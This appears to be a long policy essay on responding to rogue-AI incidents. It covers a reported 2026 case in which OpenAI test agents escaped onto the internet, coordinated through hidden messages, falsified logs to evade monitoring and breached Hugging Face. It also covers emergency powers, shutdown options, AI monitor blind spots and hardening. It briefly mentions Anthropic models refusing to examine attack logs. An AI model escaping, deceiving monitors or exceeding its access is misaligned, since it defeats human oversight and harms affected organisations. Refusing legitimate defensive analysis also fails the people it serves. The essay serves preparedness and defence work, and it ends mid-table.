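The agents were taking internal tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the earlier events from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

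| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI starts training a new experimental model |
| mid-May | agents begin leaving messages for one another on an internal system |
| 26 May | agents first reach the internet indirectly |
| 4 July | agents overload the internal system; OpenAI repairs a flaw and deletes the messages |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
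| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |

The agents found a way onto the internet 46 days before the attack, and OpenAI had a clear warning a week before it. OpenAI fixed one flaw, but the agents then got out through another.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays the claim in its title, but OpenAI apparently didn't know for most of that time that it was responsible for the attack. According to Willison, it found out only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because the attackers had used them. For anyone writing an emergency plan, this is more worrying than concealment, because a developer can't report an attack that it hasn't noticed.

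Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A monitor that relied on those logs could have missed the activity.

### Reporting it

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records and found an earlier incident. In June, an internal model that it had asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

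| Step | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the incident | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The agency reads the email | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | about 4 days |

The whole sequence took 88 days, and the government was responsible for fewer than six of them. The time before the email was 83 days by Australian dates. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84, but this seems to combine an American date with an Australian one.

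The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said staff checked it once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI's first report also appears to have been wrong. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated this and called the incident "low impact". But OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials and internal files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Neither account mentions access to anyone's medical records. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

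Legal deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so they could shorten the 29 days but not the 54. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. China's rules, which cover cyber incidents in general, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious ones.

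A short deadline also doesn't help with incidents that the law doesn't cover. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare incident might not have qualified. OpenAI had its own disclosure scheme, but Tom's Hardware reports that the scheme puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". OpenAI published six reports on 16 September, and none of them covered the Medicare incident.

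Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees of AI companies who speak up. Protecting employees might have mattered more in these cases, since an engineer who noticed strange messages in May could have raised the alarm before the company reached any conclusion.

People would notice within minutes if robots attacked a port, but they might not notice an AI that had entered a robot maker's update servers. That kind of intrusion would look more like the Medicare incident. If left undisturbed for 54 days, the AI could reach nearly every robot that shared a flaw.

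### Judging how serious it is

"Low impact" was a reasonable label for an intrusion into a statistics portal. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when similar behaviour becomes a national emergency, and companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate.

Apollo Research offers one scale for loss of control, with three levels. It reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" does less harm than the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

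Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, instead asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the AI, removing the threat and recovering. If it would be impossible, no response would work, so only what governments do beforehand can help.

These scales mostly agree on the cases discussed here. The Medicare incident was a deviation on Apollo's scale and too small for Gruetzemacher's. RAND's port attack, if a rogue AI directed it, would probably be bounded on Apollo's scale and extremely costly on Gruetzemacher's. The scales differ over an AI that took permanent control but left people alive. That would be impossible to reverse on Gruetzemacher's scale, but it doesn't fit any of Apollo's degrees.

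Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI intends to undermine human control, from accidental ones, in which many systems interact badly or people become too dependent on them. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic interruptions that people can quickly reset. American stock exchanges already use them, pausing trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. An adversarial AI would adapt to an automatic rule, so for adversarial incidents he recommends steps that officials authorise as the danger grows.

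The mildest steps include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next level includes shutting down networks and cutting off the AI's access to compute. At the highest level, governments would cut power and stop factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, factories, power and robots.

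The weakness of this scheme is that responders may not know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. A circuit breaker that pauses the affected model of robot would be a sensible first step whichever kind it is. It would do much less about dependence, because a country that had relied on robots for thirty years couldn't end that reliance with a short pause.

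Gruetzemacher's more hopeful idea is that governments can make otherwise unwinnable conflicts winnable, though costly. For example, robots' hardware could require cryptographic authorisation, and people could keep physical switches for shutting down power. He argues that such measures are politically easier than pausing AI development and might deter an AI from attacking. They would still cost robot makers money, so they may be politically difficult too.

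Apollo is less optimistic about how long prevention will work. It expects society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough access and ability that a single malfunction could cause a disaster. It therefore recommends writing comprehensive, easy-to-execute emergency plans before highly advanced systems are in wide use.

### Who can declare an emergency and order machines off

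On 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and about 4,500 landed safely within a few hours. The agency had clear authority, knew where most of the aircraft were, and could speak to their pilots. No US agency has the same authority over robots in general or a list of where they are.

The aviation agency could ground drones, and the road safety regulator can order recalls of dangerous cars, though usually after an investigation. The president can declare a national emergency and, under a 1934 law, close radio stations. He could close wired networks under that law only by proclaiming a war or the threat of one, and a court might not accept that a rogue AI counts as either. No federal official has a clear power to make a developer switch off a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power.

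British ministers have broader powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament, including regulations to seize or destroy property. They could probably use these powers to order a fleet of robots switched off without a new law. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has expertise in testing models but no legal power to stop one.

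The European Commission can order a developer to recall an AI model, but EU member states run the police, the armed forces and most emergency services. A recall order would achieve little if the developer had already lost control of the model.

China's national emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the State Council reissued in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four kinds and four levels of severity. Local governments usually respond first, and higher authorities take over as an emergency gets worse. The national plan leaves most of the detail to more specialised plans.

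China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, proposes some of that detail. It discusses loss of control and recommends that people keep the ability to intervene in AI systems and stop them. The recommendations are not binding, but Chinese companies are used to obeying regulators at short notice. Chinese officials might therefore stop a fleet faster than officials elsewhere could. It may be harder, though, to get bad news to them. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

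| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | mainly developers | mainly developers | mainly developers | mainly developers |
| Receive developers' reports | state agencies | no AI-specific legal duty to report | the Commission's AI Office | cyberspace regulators, for cyber incidents |
| Judge severity | White House and federal agencies | ministers and security agencies | mostly member states | local, then central government |
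| Declare an emergency | president or governors | ministers | member states | central authorities |
| Order a model off | nobody with clear federal authority | ministers, by emergency regulation | European Commission | regulators |
| Order a fleet off | different agencies for different robots | ministers, by emergency regulation | mostly member states | regulators and governments |
| Warn the public | federal, state and local officials | ministers and emergency services | member states | government at the relevant level |
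| Stand down | president, Congress or governors | ministers, or automatic expiry | member states | government running the response |

None of these governments can by itself order the shutdown of a model running in another country. If a rogue AI in an American data centre directed robots in Shanghai, Chinese officials could stop the robots or cut the connection, but they would need American help to stop the AI.

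### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have spent three years discussing how to ask for that kind of help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at 2024 talks in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

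In September the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue about risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end of the line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models, but public statements don't explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

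The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

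Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Suppose OpenAI's model had entered a Chinese health portal in June. OpenAI might not have known for 54 days, and no federal law would clearly have required it to tell Washington then, so the American official on the line might have had nothing to report.

An honest warning might also not convince anyone. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could falsely blame a rogue AI, so the other side would want evidence, such as logs or a copy of the model. This evidence could contain commercial and military secrets, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

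A phone line between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, described Xi's position more generally as keeping AI under human control. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Bessent's wording would not require a person to approve every strike.

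The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that both leaders are expected to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they may have another chance to settle the channel's details. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

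### Warnings and false alarms

In Australia, officials at first tried to control when the public would learn of the Medicare incident. Information Age reports that the chief information security officer at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Keeping a flaw secret until engineers have repaired it can stop other attackers from using it. The case for telling owners early is stronger with robots, because owners who know about a flaw can unplug machines that might hurt them.

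False warnings also do harm. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones.

Automatic monitoring could produce many false alarms. A system that checks 1,000 robot fleets once a day and wrongly raises an alarm in one of every 1,000 checks would produce 365 false alarms a year. If a second, independent check with the same error rate had to confirm each alarm before anyone acted, confirmed false alarms would fall to about one every three years. But if real emergencies happened once a decade, most confirmed alarms would still be false.

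The first response to an alarm should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as a short pause for one model of robot, provided the robots can stop somewhere safe. This could allow a second check before anyone shuts down a city's networks.

### Abuse of power, and who has the expertise

A government could also declare a false emergency on purpose. In 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. An invented AI threat might be a more convincing excuse for a shutdown, because outsiders would find it hard to check.

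Time limits on emergency powers help only if somebody enforces them. American presidents must renew a national emergency every year to keep it in force, yet one concerning Iran has lasted more than four decades. Britain's 30-day limit on emergency regulations is stricter, although ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire. An independent technical body that examined the evidence for an emergency within days would be a useful extra check on both systems.

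Much of the expertise such a body would need is in the AI companies. Australia's signals intelligence agency had to wait five days for a scheduled call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. James reports that when Hugging Face analysed the July attack, Anthropic's models refused to examine the logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model.

Governments can still do some of the work themselves. Services Australia's own staff and testers confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting to check it. A plan could arrange the rest in advance, including access to suitable AI models and a contact at each developer who answers day and night, as promptly as California requires driverless car companies to answer.

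OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Parliament would need some way to test these measures without relying on OpenAI's account.

### Standing down

Ending the emergency may be harder than declaring it. Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will face the same emergency again. He warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to release it.

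Dormant copies would be very hard to find in a large fleet. Suppose ten of 10 million robots carry one. If inspectors examine a random 1% of the fleet, which is 100,000 robots, the chance that they find even one copy is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

They would have to examine about a quarter of the fleet for a 95% chance of finding one, and they might still miss the others. Replacing the software on every robot before restarting it would be safer but could take months, and owners who depended on the robots would press for an earlier restart.

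## Cutting a rogue AI off from computers and networks

An AI needs computers to run on and networks to reach other computers and most robots, so responders can try to take away either. They might start by revoking its accounts and isolating its network. If that failed, they could cut power to its data centre or, in the worst case, disrupt the internet. Wider measures can reach more copies of the AI, but they also hurt more bystanders. The times in this table are rough estimates.

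| Measure | Who can take it | Time needed | Damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts | the developer and every service the AI has entered | minutes, once somebody notices | usually small |
| Isolate a network | its owner or internet provider | minutes to hours | stops other work that needs the connection |
| Cut power to a data centre | the operator, or a utility with the operator's help | minutes to days | cuts off every customer in the building |
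| Disrupt the internet | many organisations in many countries | hours to days, if it works at all | severe, and worse each day |

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) explains why switching off one computer probably wouldn't stop a rogue AI in the worst case. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a rogue AI trying to survive would copy itself to every server it could reach. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when the AI still depends on computers that responders can identify. A one-terabyte model can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, so this period could be very short.

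### Revoking accounts

An AI agent logs in to other systems with passwords and digital keys, and whoever issued them can cancel them. Salesforce sells a product called Agent Kill Switch for this purpose. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the product manages, but agents can also find other credentials. In July, OpenAI's agents used login details that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and OpenAI couldn't cancel those.

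Even inside one company, this narrow measure can take a long time. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, the company took a compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

After another alert on 19 July, responders worked faster. Early on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and that day they blocked outbound network access for the research systems involved. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had missed. The shutdown took ten days on computers that OpenAI controlled.

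OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Axios reports that when a monitoring AI raises an alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which makes sense if a model can copy itself twice in the 30 minutes responders have to check an alarm.

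Automatic shutdowns can't stop attacks that the monitoring misses. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and reliably caught only eight. If it had missed attacks at random half the time, the chance of missing a given attack ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. The results therefore suggest that the system has blind spots, so running the same monitor again wouldn't help much.

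The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to take graded steps against their own models. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists blocking accounts, reducing a model's compute, disabling particular capabilities and shutting the model down completely. The developer would carry out these steps, but the Department of Homeland Security could order them.

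According to Anadolu, the bill covers companies that offer a model to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The model most responsible for the July attack was an internal prototype with no outside users, so the bill might not have covered it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, worries that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

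### Isolating a network or cutting its power

If responders can't find every account an AI uses, they can disconnect the network it is on. The network's owner can do this quickly, but the damage depends on what else needs the connection. A warehouse with its robots on a separate network can disconnect them and keep using its computers. If everything shares one network, disconnecting the robots also cuts off orders, payments and telephones.

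Isolation doesn't stop an AI from running, so responders may also want to cut the power. The operator of a data centre can shut down its servers or open the circuit breakers. An electricity company would have more trouble shutting the centre down from outside, because large data centres have batteries and generators that can often keep them running for a day or more. If the AI had taken over the building's control systems, somebody would have to go inside and open the breakers by hand.

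Cutting the power also affects the other organisations that use the building. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline, many of them for weeks. A planned shutdown would do less lasting damage because the equipment wouldn't burn, but services would still stop while the power was off.

This may be acceptable if it stops a dangerous AI that is in only one place. Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would involve just two or three data centres. He expects an AI to go from one site to being widely copied, because an AI that can spread to a second site can probably spread further.

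If the AI has copies at 50 sites, and each shutdown has an independent 1% chance of failing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one copy survives. The survivor would have much less compute, which might give people time to find it, but it could start copying itself again. Responders would therefore want to shut down all the sites at the same time, but some might be in countries that refuse to help.

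### Three ways to disrupt the internet

The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks that carry one another's traffic. In his November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer considers three ways to break those connections. He chose measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

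The least visible option is to disrupt routing. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and other networks use these announcements to choose a path for their traffic. If a network withdraws its announcements, traffic can't find it, even though its computers are still running. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021, making Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unreachable for about six hours. In 2011, Egypt's government deliberately ordered a handful of internet providers to withdraw theirs.

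To do this worldwide, a government would need nearly all the large backbone networks to withdraw their announcements at almost the same time. Vermeer thinks most of these networks are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change, and some would automatically try to reverse it. Even if the withdrawal worked, a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks and private links.

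The United States has more influence over the domain-name system, which translates memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the 12 are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Taking control of all 12 at once would still be extremely difficult.

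Shutting down the root servers would also take time to take effect, because many other computers keep local copies of the records. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and never look up a name. This option might therefore do more to stop people from using the internet than to stop the AI.

Responders could also attack the physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points worldwide. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Much internet traffic passes through a few places. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 went through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia.

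Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and he considers it impossible to do fast enough to be useful. Satellites would keep working, and so would the private cables that big technology companies built to bypass the public exchanges.

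If responders cut 99% of the network capacity between two continents, copying a terabyte model would take about 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, so a rogue AI would spread more slowly. But the remaining 1% would be more than enough for existing copies to coordinate through short text messages, as OpenAI's agents did before and during the July attack.

### The price of an internet shutdown

Banks, factories, emergency services and traffic control all use the internet, and so would the people trying to stop the AI. During Facebook's outage, engineers lost some of the internal tools they normally used to fix such problems. After a worldwide internet shutdown, responders would have to compare evidence, reach foreign governments and send instructions to data centres by whatever other means they had prepared.

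Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains could collapse if the disruption lasted for days. He suggests that governments take a measure only when the harm from the AI is roughly as large as the harm from the measure. This rule is sensible, but it is hard to follow when the AI has done little damage so far and may soon do much more. If a government waited until the damage matched the harm from an internet shutdown, copies of the AI might already be everywhere.

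None of the three options removes the AI from the computers it occupies. Responders would have to find and erase its copies during the shutdown, without internet access.

Vermeer concludes that countries would do better to plan coordinated local, regional and national responses before a crisis. Each country has more control over its own providers than over those abroad, so 30 governments that had agreed on a plan could probably isolate their networks faster than one government could disconnect all 30 countries. This would still be very disruptive, but officials could keep some connections open, such as those between hospitals.

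### AI tools that fight the rogue AI

Vermeer also considers using software to attack the AI. One kind, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving the AI less for anything harmful. The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It is the only option in the paper meant to erase the AI while leaving the infrastructure intact.

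Using a program to hunt down a rogue AI has a small precedent. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a self-copying program that deleted another one, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster exploited. Welchia probably cleaned many computers, but its traffic clogged the networks of companies and government agencies. A rogue AI might also adapt to being hunted, which Blaster, a simple program, couldn't do.

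Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative because nobody has built them, and it isn't clear that anyone could give them all the abilities they would need. Digital vermin would have to keep changing themselves to survive on computers the rogue AI was defending. Their makers would ideally include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

The hunter's more basic problem is that it would have to be capable enough to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control. The restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose, and without them people could end up with two rogue AIs. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal compute from many scattered machines. Vermeer still thinks these tools look more likely to work than shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses.

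The hunter also has to work faster than the AI spreads. Suppose that each occupied computer leads to *b* new ones a day, and that the hunter then cleans a fraction *r* of the total. The number of occupied computers changes from one day to the next as follows:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t \times (1+b) \times (1-r)$$

The number of computers the AI occupies falls only if *r*, the fraction the hunter cleans each day, is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the AI's daily growth rate. If the AI doubles that number every day, the hunter must clean more than half of the computers daily. If a slower network cuts the AI's growth to 10% a day, cleaning a little over 9% daily is enough.

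That seems a good argument for using the hunter during an internet shutdown, but the shutdown would slow the hunter too. Vermeer suggests releasing the tools first and restricting the internet afterwards, so that any surviving copies have trouble spreading. But the AI would then have a working network while the hunter was chasing it. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly to remove an AI that responders had already contained, because the tools can't cut off its compute or power as quickly as a direct shutdown can.

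### What disconnected robots would do

The effect on robots depends mostly on how much of their software is on board. The table lists the most likely effects, though makers can program robots to respond differently.

| Robot | What runs on board | What happens when the network goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that a person steers remotely | basic controls | stops, or follows a preset rule such as flying home |
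| Robot directed by a model in a data centre | balance and obstacle avoidance | stops, or falls back on a simple routine such as returning to its charger |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | navigation, in many models | often keeps cleaning |
| Driverless car | driving software | parks, stops or keeps driving, depending on its rules |
| Humanoid with a small general model | enough to interpret some instructions | may carry on with its task, but less capably |
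| Future robot with AGI on board | everything it needs to plan and act | keeps pursuing its aims |

Disconnection is most useful against a fleet that depends on data centres. If one misaligned model in three data centres directs a million robots, responders have to reach three buildings instead of a million machines. They also have to reach any backup sites, because a well-designed fleet switches to another data centre when one fails. If the AI is abroad, cutting a country's international links would protect the robots there from it. This would not work if the AI and the robots are in the same country, such as a model in Virginia directing robots in Los Angeles.

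Responders also have to cut the network before the machines receive their orders. A driverless truck with a destination and departure time in its memory may not need the network again. This is a serious problem in RAND's port scenario, because a drone needs only the location of an oil tank and enough navigation software to get there. Cutting the network after the machines set off would stop the attacker from changing the plan, but might not save the port.

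Disconnection would still weaken robots with enough onboard compute to keep attacking, because each would have only the information from its own sensors and from nearby robots. The robots might pass messages by short-range radio, as one Unitree robot could infect another over Bluetooth. Cutting off the chargers would then matter more than cutting off the internet. People near the robots would still need some other protection until the batteries ran down.

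Disconnecting a fleet also blocks remote shutdown commands and security updates, so responders should send the shutdown command first, give the robots a short time to shut down, and then cut the network. If the robots need permits that expire, a long network failure will stop the harmless ones too. A national internet shutdown could also strand driverless cars in traffic, as reportedly happened in Wuhan, if they are programmed to stop wherever they lose contact with their servers.

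### Hardening infrastructure in advance

All these measures would work better if engineers had prepared for them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. However clever an AI is, it can't send a radio signal through a properly sealed metal enclosure or turn a physical switch without a device that can move it. Engineers would aim to block the attacks that are certain to succeed, leaving the AI to rely on uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it.

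Gruetzemacher proposes physical switches for shutting down power. Restarting a large power system would require two people to confirm their identities on site. He also wants emergency cut-offs to fail in the disconnected position, so that an AI that sabotages the cut-off disconnects itself. Preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown would also make leaders more willing to order one, because they would have more reason to expect people to survive it.

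This preparation could include AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The licences would work like the expiring permits for robots, but they could cut off an AI's compute wherever the chips were. Licensed chips inside robots could eventually stop even those that keep working when disconnected. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need much better protection against tampering, and countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips included it. Most chips already in use would lack it, and the weaker chips in many robots might not count as cutting-edge.

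*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on RAND's work, doubts that existing safeguards are anywhere near strong enough. Without help from a superintelligence, people designed the Stuxnet computer worm, which reached equipment with no internet connection in an Iranian nuclear plant. People can also give away passwords or open sealed rooms. The commentary adds that hardening could take years and would have to cover weapons, water, food, power stations and driverless cars, and that few political leaders think the danger is real.

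It makes a more hopeful case for requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard, and three guards must agree. If the guards decide independently, the AI has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. If it tries this at 1,000 sites, it has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, but it would fail at nearly all of them and somebody would probably report the attempt. The guards' decisions might not be independent, though, if one convincing fake video call from their manager could fool all three.

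The commentary also points out that hardening has the advantage of not depending on who built the AI. A secure power station is equally protected against a model that a criminal downloaded and one that escaped from a large company. Off switches at AI companies can't stop downloaded copies, because the companies have no control over those copies.

Some of this work could start at the data centres. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest, as one safeguard, limiting how fast data can leave a system. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte model would take more than nine days to get out, which is long enough for even a slow response. A 7-gigabyte model, the kind a robot might carry, would take only about an hour and a half. The limit would do even less to stop orders to robots, because a million commands of one kilobyte each could leave in 13 minutes.

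## Physical defence against machines that outnumber people

Disconnecting robots from their network would not stop those that already have their orders, and it would do little against future robots that could plan for themselves. People would have to stop these machines physically, by fighting them, cutting off their energy and parts, or destroying their electronics.

### What numbers are worth

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers matter in a battle where all the fighters can aim at one another. Suppose that *P* people face *R* robots. Each minute, a person disables *p* robots on average and a robot disables *r* people, so the two sides shrink like this:

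$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -rR \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -pP$$

It follows from these equations that *pP*² − *rR*² stays the same throughout the battle. If it is zero, the two sides wipe each other out, so the condition for a draw is

$$\frac{p}{r} = \left(\frac{R}{P}\right)^2$$

Under Lanchester's square law, if robots outnumber people three to one, each person has to be nine times as effective as each robot to draw. This is because the robots have three times as many attackers and people have three times as many opponents to disable. If people and robots were equally effective, 3,000 robots would defeat 1,000 people and have about 2,828 left.

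Effectiveness covers weapons, armour, speed and aim. A soldier in an armoured vehicle could easily be nine times as effective as an unarmed delivery robot, but probably not nine times as effective as an armed drone. A robot vacuum cleaner has an *r* of almost zero, so *R* should include only robots that can fight, which leaves out most robots today.

### When the square law fails

The square law assumes that every fighter is within range of the enemy. In a narrow corridor where opponents meet one at a time, the robots at the back can only replace those that fall. A linear law then applies, and people outnumbered three to one need to be only three times as effective. Real battles usually mix the two, so some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise.

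| Robots per person | Needed to draw, square law | Exponent of 1.5 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times as effective | 5.2 times | 3 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

People also do better if the robots arrive in separate groups. If *R* robots come in *k* equal groups, one after another, their combined strength under the square law falls from *R*² to

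$$k \times \left(\frac{R}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{R^2}{k}$$

Three thousand robots in nine groups would therefore be an even match for 1,000 equally effective people. They could be divided this way if they were scattered across a city or had to cross one bridge. But an AI that coordinated them could wait to attack until they had gathered, and drones could fly over the bridge's defenders.

Distance from their chargers weakens robots too. If a robot's battery lasts two hours and it has to walk half an hour each way to its charger, it can fight for only one hour in every two. At most half of the fleet can be fighting at once, which cuts the fleet's strength under the square law to a quarter. Recharging time would reduce the fleet's strength further.

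All these calculations assume that the two sides fight each other. In RAND's port scenario, the machines carry explosives to oil tanks instead of fighting the defenders. If 500 vehicles and drones attacked and the defenders stopped 90% of them, the other 50 could still set the port on fire, so the defenders could fail even if they had few losses.

### How many drones Ukraine stops

Ukraine probably has more experience than any other country in stopping large numbers of unmanned machines. Many are Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones now built in Russia that fly to a target and explode. A hijacked cargo drone carrying explosives to an oil tank would pose a similar problem.

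Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shahed drones that Russia launched in October 2026, or 75%, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Newer, jet-powered Shaheds are harder to stop. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives figures for late November, and *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, gives an interception rate for ballistic missiles.

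| Weapon | Period in 2026 | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Shaheds | October | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
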